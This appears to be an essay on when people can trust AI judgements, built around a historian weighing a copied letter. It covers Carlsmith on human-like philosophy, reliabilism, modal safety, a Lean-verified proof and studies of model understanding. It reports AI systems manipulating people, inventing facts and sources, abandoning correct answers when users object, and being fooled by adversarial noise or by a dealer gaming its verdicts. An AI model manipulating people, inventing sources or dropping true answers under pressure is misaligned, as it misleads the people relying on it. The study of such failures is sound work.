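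If Davidson was right, the historian cannot understand a partner whose standards are wholly foreign to her, but the two can still disagree a great deal. Most of the beliefs that charity requires two people to share are mundane, such as that fire burns paper and that letters have writers, and people who agree on all of them can still disagree about burned originals. The system also answers in English, which other people gave its meaning, so the historian does not have to translate its language from scratch. A charitable reader may find good sense in a sentence that a poor process produced. Her ability to understand the system is therefore only weak evidence that it shares her standards on difficult letters.

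Language models sometimes fail at tasks that seem easier than others they do well. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this puzzle to one social scientists have long faced about strange behaviour in other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists developed for it, which they think also help us see when to regard behaviour as irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

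A case from anthropology gives a reason to be slow to call a belief irrational. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on the people sitting under it. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while those people were there. An outsider may think this explanation false, but it addresses a coincidence that the termite damage does not explain.

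Suppose the historian's system gives family copies less weight than she does. If it does this for letter after letter, explains that families tend to improve their ancestors' prose, and gives more weight to copies of dull business letters that nobody would want to improve, she has some reason to think it has a different standard that she might learn from. But if it calls the dealer's story "too convenient" when she mentions the fire first and "quite plausible" when she mentions it last, no sensible standard would explain the difference. She would do better to look for what caused the inconsistency, as she would if a tired colleague misread a date.

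Consistency alone does not distinguish a standard from a fault, because a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is also consistent. We call the thermometer faulty because we can compare its reading with the actual temperature. Similarly, the historian could in principle find out how often family copies are accurate. But for some questions, there is nothing to check an answer against.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

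*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith, considers questions of this sort. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He is interested in how people apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers do this deliberately. They may propose that knowledge is justified true belief, and then consider a man who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is justified and true, but most people deny that he knows the time. Philosophers then adjust the definition, or sometimes reject the intuition, until the two fit as well as possible.

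AI systems will have to extend concepts to many cases that nobody has met before. Carlsmith thinks that four things are plausibly true of many of these cases:

- There is no objectively correct way to extend the concept.
- People still care which way someone extends it.
- They do not understand very well which way they want.
- The way they want is complicated, and depends on accidents of human psychology.

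Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values may answer differently, but so may people who start from the same values and develop them differently. Someone may want the question settled by a particular method because it is in some sense "ours", even if they can't say what the method is. He therefore calls such philosophy "human-like" rather than correct. Teaching it to an AI system may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, where all rational beings might converge. He accepts that people also differ among themselves, which raises the question of whose philosophy the system should follow.

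Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. A system has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and it has the disposition if it actually does philosophy that way. A system can have the capability without the disposition, just as a skilled forger can know exactly how an honest historian would judge a letter without being honest. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy of this kind. That doesn't establish whether a particular system in use today has it, and Carlsmith agrees that how early the capability arrives could matter.

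He therefore worries more about disposition. Even an alien species would probably come to judge the safety of a new technology much as we do, because whether it works safely is a matter of fact. An AI system might learn good habits for such questions from its training in other subjects. Other minds may be less likely to arrive at human ways of extending moral concepts. No experiment ever shows which extension was right, and people can agree on a mistaken one.

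Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people are unsure about emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict and control human reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would face much stranger cases. It could not always ask people what they think, because they might be unable to understand the situation or there might be no time. It might also foresee that people would give opposite answers depending on how it described the case, so its choice of description could itself be manipulative. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation by AI systems would be a catastrophe from which humanity might not recover.

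The same question arises on a small scale with the letter. When the system describes the dealer's profit alongside the undocumented fire, it gives the kind of description that McDowell counted as an appeal to reason. The historian has no complete rule for telling whether this is persuasion or manipulation. A record of correct verdicts would not settle it, because manipulation can also produce true beliefs.

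Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that people often overstate how humanlike an AI system's concepts need to be. A system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of extending it might still be honest in every case that matters. Honest people also differ a little over what counts as honest. A system that uses honesty to limit its behaviour, rather than trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to stretch the concept to strange cases. Many borderline cases matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without serious consequences. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill people or lie about its motives, and when a well-behaved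 system is unsure about something subtler, it can often ask.

He adds that likeness tends to matter most when the stakes are high and the right extension is subtle. For many of these cases, he suggests that developers could first build systems that behave safely and do work that doesn't require close likeness, then use those systems to help with the harder problem. Manipulation may need to be addressed sooner, because those systems might already be able to manipulate the people working with them.

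### A more hopeful view

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that some of these questions have no single right answer, while Bentham's Bulldog mostly asks how a machine could find one.

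The essay's main argument is an analogy with people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and knowledge of philosophy did not help with that. Yet we seem to know many things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. If a general ability to reason gave us this knowledge, it might do the same for machines, especially if their developers aim for it.

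Bentham's Bulldog credits the most promising plan to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and others might prefer simple theories even when these fit the data less well. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers the questions whose answers can't be checked.

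The plan works only if the same way of reasoning is best for both kinds of question. Two systems might do equally well at mathematics and forecasting but disagree about the pigs, and then their scores would give no reason to prefer either answer. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this danger and grants that even a system that reasons well may need to start with the right moral intuitions. Another of the essay's plans is for philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and for the best systems to grade their successors, but an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

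The essay also considers the idea that moral truths are facts about what we would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make them easier for AI to discover, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. That works in simple cases, such as checking what people say after a week of discussion. It is much less clear that it works for ideal reflection, because people would first have to decide, by their own standards, which changes to a person's views count as improvements.

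### What the world settles

Whether the daughter copied the letter is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's standards, even if the fire destroyed all the evidence. On such questions, a system with foreign standards can be reliable in the ordinary sense that a high proportion of its answers are true. People who share none of its standards can find this out by comparing its answers with what happened. The historian could then rely on it as she could rely on Norman once someone had checked him.

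Suppose, however, that the dealer's story is true. The historian still has to decide whether to catalogue the sheet as a genuine letter of 1791. There are facts about who composed the letter, who copied it and which word she changed, but whether a copy with one altered word counts as genuine also depends on what historians want to use the word "genuine" for.

Suppose two systems each classify a hundred documents, twenty of which are altered family copies. Both classify the other eighty correctly, but only the first calls the altered copies genuine. If altered copies count as genuine, the first system is right about all hundred documents and the second about eighty; if they do not, the scores are reversed. Nobody can say which system is more reliable without first deciding whether altered copies count as genuine, which is the question the systems disagree about.

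An archive could adopt a rule for altered copies and score both systems by it. But the rule may not cover a copy in which the daughter corrected only the spelling, or one that she wrote out from memory after the fire. For these cases, the historian needs a system that extends the concept as she and her colleagues would on reflection, because agreement with their standards is part of what makes an answer right. Their standards do not settle matters of fact, so a system would still be mistaken if it called the sheet genuine because it had wrongly concluded that the author wrote it out himself.

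Checking a system's past verdicts can only partly settle how confident the historian should be in the dealer's story. If a system gives many such stories a probability of 40% and four out of five turn out to be true, its figures are too low by anyone's standards. Within the limits set by such checks, a permissivist will say that two people could reasonably give the same story somewhat different probabilities. A drop from 70% to 40% is large enough for these checks to help assess it, so the historian could lower her confidence that far on the word of a system whose standards differ from hers, if somebody had checked its verdicts on enough similar stories. But people can seldom check such a story when the original has burned.

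## Track records and machine-checked results

When people cannot check a verdict, they usually ask how often its source has been right before. The historian can ask this about her AI system without knowing how it reaches its verdicts. Some philosophers think a good enough record would justify her in believing its verdicts. Others reply that a source can be right nearly all the time and still be unfit to trust. The dispute matters less in mathematics, because a computer can now check every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI found it.

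### Reliability without transparency

A large computer simulation runs through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable one will probably make another good cup tomorrow if it is still available. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

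Goldman did not require a believer to have any reason to think the process behind her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, since scientists put a great deal of work into finding such reasons. Scientists look at a technique's past successes and failures. Programmers verify that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists validate it by comparing its results with measurements. Scientists also build several quite different models of the same thing and check whether the results agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy twice, once with simulated individuals and once with whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the share of people affected was 5–10% higher in the second. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself, because it may be idiosyncratic.

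Only some of this evidence is available for a language model. There are no equations for judging old letters, so nobody can verify the system that way. The historian can compare its answers with known facts. She can also put the same question to several models, though their agreement is weaker evidence if they share training text.

Durán and Jongsma apply the view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no doctor can follow. If the program is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right. The staff would still need evidence of reliability if a second program displayed the workings of the first, because they would then need a reason to believe the second program.

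Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put the baby's safety first. Likewise, even if the historian is right to give the daughter's copy a probability of 40%, she still has to decide whether to buy it.

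A good average can also hide a disastrous error. Paul Humphreys argued that one sufficiently serious mistake may be reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if such mistakes are too rare to change its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on the slower Ariane 4, but on the new rocket, the horizontal speed value grew too large for the 16 bits the software allotted.

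Durán replies to Humphreys that such a failure usually shows that people relied on the wrong evidence or lacked some they needed. The flights of Ariane 4 were good evidence about Ariane 4 but not about Ariane 5. Durán therefore recommends making claims of reliability conditional on context, since software may be reliable for bare faces but not for faces in surgical masks. He also describes a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs with about 95% accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy came from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and nothing in the network reflected a theory of why people commit crimes.

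I think this is the right way to defend reliabilism, but it makes the defence less useful to the historian. She now needs to know whether the daughter's copy is in the same context as the fifty letters she and the system agreed on, and nobody has said how similar two letters have to be to count as being in the same context.

### The parachute and the lottery ticket

Pritchard, who also denies that generative AI can believe what it tells us, accepts that it is reliable in the sense that most of its answers are true. But he argues that it is unfit even for the kind of reliance we place on equipment, because it lacks modal safety (which is unrelated to AI safety). An outcome is modally safe if it could not easily have gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard as the main defenders of the view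 that knowledge requires modal safety, meaning that I know something only if I could not easily have believed it falsely.

Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails on every jump. He argues that nobody should trust it, even though it is reliable. He also imagines someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but she does not know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. He adds that you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket merely because it was unlikely to win. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

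The parachute is a poor example, because any sensible person would refuse to jump with a one in a hundred chance of dying, however smoothly the parachute opened the other ninety-nine times. Suppose instead that two parachutes each fail once in a million jumps, one because it nearly jams every time and the other because of a rare fault in the cloth. A jumper who was certain of both figures would have no reason to prefer either. In practice she would avoid the one that nearly jams, because the near-jams are a sign that a little damp or wear might make it fail much more often than its record suggests.

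The lottery ticket is a better example, since it suggests that knowledge requires more than a high probability. Philosophers disagree about whether the additional requirement is modal safety. In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh argues that someone can know a thing without being safe from error in this sense, and that safety does not always explain why a belief based on statistics falls short of knowledge. Vandenburgh proposes asking instead whether the evidence is non-accidentally connected to the facts. *Beware of Safety* goes further and argues that safety, as philosophers commonly understand it, has no place in the theory of knowledge.

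Even if Pritchard is right about knowledge, the historian was only judging how probable the dealer's story is. She lowered her confidence in it from 70% to 40%, which is not a claim to know whether it is true. To make that judgment, she needs to know how likely the system is to be right. Pritchard's argument applies more directly when the historian enters the date of the bridge in her catalogue on the system's word.

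### Invention and retraction

Pritchard supports his claim that generative AI is unsafe with two main observations. It sometimes invents facts and even the sources for them, and it usually withdraws the invention at once when a user objects. A confused expert would at least be trying to get things right, and a liar would probably defend the lie. Pritchard concludes that the system is indifferent to truth, so it gives true answers by default but could easily give a false one.

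How often a model invents things depends heavily on its training. OpenAI (2025), in *Why language models hallucinate*, compared two of its models on a set of hard factual questions with short answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models, both now old, had about the same knowledge, but one guessed almost every time and the other often responded that it did not know. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. These figures are evidence against treating frequent invention as a fixed feature of generative AI. They do not show how often a 2026 model would make up an archive reference for the historian, because neither test required one.

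A model that readily retracts its answers shows indifference to truth only if it gives up true answers as readily as false ones. If it gave up only false ones, challenges would make it more accurate. Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) by asking ten language models to classify texts and then questioning their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. This supports Pritchard's description of the models of that time, though a 2026 model might do better. The historian could test her own system by objecting to ten dates she knows are right and ten she knows are wrong.

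Fragility is also easy to measure in a language model. She can ask a hundred times, in different words and in separate conversations, when the bridge opened. If the answer is always 1794, the model could not easily have given another. If she asks for the shelfmark of the bridge committee's minutes and gets a different one each time, the model is making them up. The test does not catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, such as one it learned from a popular guidebook. But it suggests that Pritchard's conclusion is too general, since some of a model's answers are much more fragile than others. He accepts that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check what it tells them.

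### The panda and the dealer

Nikolaj Pedersen reaches a similar conclusion from errors in image recognition. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at UC Irvine, he argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are unsafe, and he cites classifiers that go wrong when someone alters an image in ways no person can see. Predictive Analytics World describes the best-known case, from 2015, in which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google added a little carefully calculated noise to a photograph of a panda that a network had classified correctly. The picture looked the same to people, but the network now confidently classified it as a gibbon. In an earlier talk, *AI as a pathway to knowledge?* (2025), Pedersen argued that a true belief from a reliable AI method needs a further condition to exclude wildly inaccurate outputs.

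Goodfellow's team had to calculate the noise, and dust on a lens would hardly ever have the same effect. So whether the network could *easily* have been wrong about the panda depends on whether anyone was trying to fool it, which is unlikely when a zookeeper is sorting her own photographs.

The historian may be at greater risk because the dealer can use the same AI system. He could try fifty versions of his story on it and bring her the one it rated most plausible. The system's record with letters that nobody had tested on it beforehand would then be poor evidence about this one. A human expert is harder to practise on, since he would probably notice the same dealer returning with different versions.

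### What the Lean checker verifies

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A traditional proof would have been far too long for anyone to check, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

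A proof in Lean is a large expression built from smaller ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not. Carroll's Tortoise out-argued Achilles because a list of rules does not apply itself, but the kernel is a program that applies its rules. In this case, people can fully state the standard for what supports what, in a form short enough for experts to read.

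The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. The proof's only direct dependency is Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Lean has had bugs, but two separately written programs are unlikely to have the same one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

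Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out cheating by assuming the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the code and then deriving it.

None of these checkers can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's version amounts to this:

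For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Recognizing that this condition is harmless takes knowledge of both mathematics and Lean. A careless author could write a similar-looking statement that covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

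Such mistakes do happen. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, a contributor who had written an earlier Lean file on the Riemann hypothesis admits that he had not fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, and that his first version was more of a sketch than a finished formalization.

Mathematicians have good reasons to accept that the formal statement Alpöge proved expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before there was a proof, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it, and the certifiers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland tested the theorem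 by using it to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. These checks still rely on ordinary human judgement about meaning, but only for one line rather than 17 million.

The checkers also do not explain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had chosen the direction of the work, but some of Claude's important suggestions were about how to combine existing methods, including some from outside his field. Lean has no rule for deciding which methods are worth combining. To find the proof, Claude needed judgement that nobody can fully state, but mathematicians could accept the result without sharing or trusting that judgement.

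The proof also raises a puzzle for anyone who defines knowledge by modal safety. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so even a person who believed the Riemann hypothesis because of a coin toss could not have believed it falsely. Philosophers usually respond by asking whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that no existing account of which other beliefs matter gives the right result in two test cases. Even without such an account, the coin is easy to distinguish from the checkers, because someone relying on a coin toss would accept a false theorem half the time, while someone relying on several separately written checkers would accept one only if they all missed the error. So people can have a very safe belief in something a language model produced if they base it on the checking. This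 fits Duede and Davey's view that a mathematician with an opaque network could be entitled to accept the result of a transparent proof checker.

### Manuscripts without a checker

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that they contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

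That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without such code. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day. The papers with code may not be a good guide to the other 400, because they are not a random sample. The model may have written code mainly for arguments that were easy to put into Lean, and those may also be the arguments it was least likely to get wrong. Mathematicians still have to read the papers without code or wait for someone they trust to read them.

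Lean, a proof checker, catches slips such as sign errors. If an AI system supplies Lean code with its manuscript, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the manuscript, and Lean checks the proof. Without the code, she has to follow the argument herself, even though the system can produce hundreds of papers at once and may not make its mistakes where a human author would.

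### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished physics problems, so that it could not have learned the answers from its training text. Each problem was a well-defined calculation that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Graders first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers turned out to be right and the errors were in the human solutions.

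If the graders had treated the human solutions as final, they would have given the model a lower score for being more accurate than the experts. A model that backed down whenever someone told it that it was wrong would have abandoned those answers, and the errors in the human solutions might have gone unnoticed.

Correcting an answer key only where a model's answers differ from it can introduce a small bias in the model's favour. Suppose the key has three wrong answers, and the model answers two of those questions correctly but gives the same wrong answer as the key on the third. Graders who recheck only the differences will give the model credit for the first two but won't discover that the third is wrong. To reduce this bias, they should also recheck a sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree.

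Physicists could settle the disagreements by redoing the calculations, but there is no calculation to redo when the historian's system and a panel of experts disagree about whether a story is too convenient. The panel may simply mark the system wrong, and sometimes it will be the panel that missed something.

### A thousand familiar successes

The historian's real question is how the system does on cases like the daughter's copy. Consider two hypotheses about it:

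- S (same): the system matches sound judgement 95% of the time in all cases.
- D (different): it matches sound judgement 95% of the time in familiar cases, but only 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the system now succeeds in a thousand familiar cases. Each success has a probability of 95% under either hypothesis, so the odds between S and D do not change. The successes are excellent evidence that the system is good at familiar cases, which both hypotheses already allow.

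Unfamiliar cases are different. Each match there is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, times as likely on S as on D. Each failure is 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely on D as on S. If the system matches sound judgement in nineteen of twenty independent unfamiliar cases, the odds shift towards S by a factor of:

(0.95¹⁹ × 0.05) / (0.60¹⁹ × 0.40) ≈ 770

Even if the historian first thought D nine times as likely as S, she should now think S about 86 times as likely as D. If the system had matched in only sixteen of the twenty cases, the result would have slightly favoured D.

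The difference between the hypotheses matters for the letter. Suppose the system matches sound judgement when it calls a false story "too convenient" or doesn't call a true one that, and that it does equally well with both. Under S, its verdict is nineteen times as likely if the dealer's story is false as if it is true, so the historian should go from 70% to about 11%. Under D, the verdict is only one and a half times as likely, so she should go to about 61%. If she thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, she should go to about 40%, as she did. A thousand more successes with ordinary letters would not change that figure, but nineteen matches in twenty unfamiliar cases would justify her in going to about 11%.

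So she would learn more about this letter from twenty of the right cases than from a thousand of the wrong ones. The right cases are hard to find, since a letter that looks peculiar to every expert may still resemble the model's training data. Once researchers publish a set of unfamiliar cases, developers may train the next model on them. The twenty cases also have to be independent. If they all depend on whether families tend to improve their ancestors' prose, a system that happens to be right about families will get them all right, and the set will provide little more evidence than a single case.

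Grading them is even harder. The historian could find family copies whose originals turned up later, withhold the originals from the system, and ask it about the copies. If she describes these copies in the same way as copies whose originals burned, the system can't tell which originals survived. It would then do worse on the copies with burned originals only if they differed in some other way, for instance if more of them came from dishonest dealers, and she can investigate whether they do.

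This method works only for questions of fact. She could ask five respected colleagues whether a copy with one altered word should count as genuine, and grade the system against their answers. If they all agreed, the case would probably be too easy to distinguish S from D. If they split three to two, it would be unclear which answer matched sound judgement.

### From mathematics to ethics and history

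A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is capable of difficult reasoning, but it may not judge letters or moral questions equally well. Matthieu Queloz (2025) gives a reason for this doubt in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Truths about a subject are systematic if they are consistent with one another and some of them support or imply others. A language model can use these connections to fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes. If most of the text implies that a town lies north of a river and one page implies that it lies south, the model can learn to discount that page.

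Queloz argues that truths about what people ought to do may be largely unsystematic. For example, it is good to be honest and good to be kind, but these truths do not imply what to tell a dying man who asks whether his son has forgiven him. A person who answers one such question correctly may still have to think the next one through. To that extent, a model cannot work out the missing answers from the ones it has, and progress will be slower than in mathematics. Queloz concludes that people should then rely less on such models and do more of the deliberating about what to do themselves.

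The argument depends on the disputed view that moral truths are unsystematic. A utilitarian, who thinks that one principle determines every right answer, will reject it. If Queloz is right, people cannot derive the missing answers either. To the extent that they manage, they rely on the kind of sensitivity that McDowell described, and a model might have learned some of it from the many cases that people have written about. But Queloz gives a good reason not to treat mathematical success as evidence of moral judgement. In mathematics, developers can train models using the dense links between truths and, now, a checker, whereas moral questions have no checker and, on his view, fewer links.

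History falls somewhere in between. Ferry receipts, council minutes and newspaper notices all bear on the date of the bridge, so a model that had learned the wrong year might find that it conflicted with all of them. There is also a true answer to whether the daughter copied the letter, but the fire may have destroyed all the evidence connected to it. The model can then rely only on what families, dealers and forgers usually do, and good reasoning cannot make up for the missing documents.

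Questions about what should count as genuine are closer to Queloz's moral cases. An archive could accept the daughter's copy and reject a similar one by a paid clerk without contradicting itself, because who made the change and why might reasonably matter. For the historian, twenty good decisions about copies would therefore probably be weaker evidence about the next decision than twenty correct dates would be about the next date.

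## Behavioural tests of how AI systems reason

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands haikus by asking him to define one and then write one. If he thinks the lines should have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, all his haikus will go wrong in the same way and she will soon notice. This short test works because pupils misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. The historian can test a colleague on twenty unusual copies for much the same reason. How much she can learn about her AI system from the same copies depends on whether it goes wrong in the ways that people do. Several experiments since 2024 bear on this question.

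### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made the teacher's reasoning precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts possible definitions and examples into correct and incorrect ones. Let *g* be the correct interpretation, and let *H* be the set of all the interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* with this property:

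if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept, but a language model could do the same and still misunderstand it, because its interpretation may not be in *H*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

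They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had given a correct definition, it often misapplied the concept. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when they had to say whether something was an example, and 40% of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one. (Mancoridis and colleagues report the 28% as 0.55, because they double the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that 1 stands for guessing.)

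These figures show a nonhuman kind of misunderstanding only if people who can give the same definitions do much better, which the experiment did not measure. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition does not show that a person understands the concept either. The post's author still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did. That seems likely for rhymes but is less clear for psychological biases, where the models had to classify real Reddit posts and behavioural scientists decided which answers were right.

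Another of their tests helps to distinguish a foreign standard from the lack of any stable standard. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then classified it in a separate query. A model with an odd but stable standard for slant rhymes would never contradict itself. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, so a foreign but stable standard cannot explain all its mistakes. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. But when the models had to write their own questions, answer them and grade the answers, o3-mini's grades failed to match the answers about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

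All these models are now old, but newer ones also sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models each had five attempts to work out the laws of an invented physical world, rewrite them as working rules, and predict what would happen. Only 6 of the 15 attempts passed. Claude Opus 4.7 failed twice, both times because its rewritten rules dropped or distorted a law it had earlier stated correctly. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five attempts but failed three because its rules were redundant or badly organised, so those failures don't suggest it misunderstood the laws.

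*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger gap in reasoning about people's minds. On one set of questions, a Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of those about what characters knew or believed, but only 27.5% of those that required it to predict or judge their behaviour. Such a model might correctly answer that a shopper does not know the crisps in her tin are mouldy, yet predict that she will complain about them instead of paying. On a second set of questions, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better at applying its understanding than at stating it.

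The historian's system may therefore explain well why burned originals are suspicious but still apply the point badly to the daughter's copy. The historian learns more by giving it copies to judge than by asking it to state its principles.

### What people expect after one right answer

If the historian sees the system date a bridge correctly, she may trust it with the date of a ferry but not with handwriting. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

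For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Their revisions were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict from the questions which pairs would change people's minds. BERT predicted a revision more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%).

Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to compare eight models with people's expectations. If a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly is *b*, the score for that question is:

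*b*, if the model answers correctly
α(1 − *b*), if it does not

A larger α gives more weight to being doubtful about questions the model gets wrong. It suits a cautious user, who relies on the model only when her confidence reaches α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with an average score of 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99% it matched them worst, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored 0.392. The difference at 99% is small, but a plausible explanation is that people who saw GPT-4 answer one question well became too confident about others that it got wrong.

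A more capable model can therefore be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably give it single-variable ones too. That would be safe with a person, because people almost always learn single-variable calculus first.

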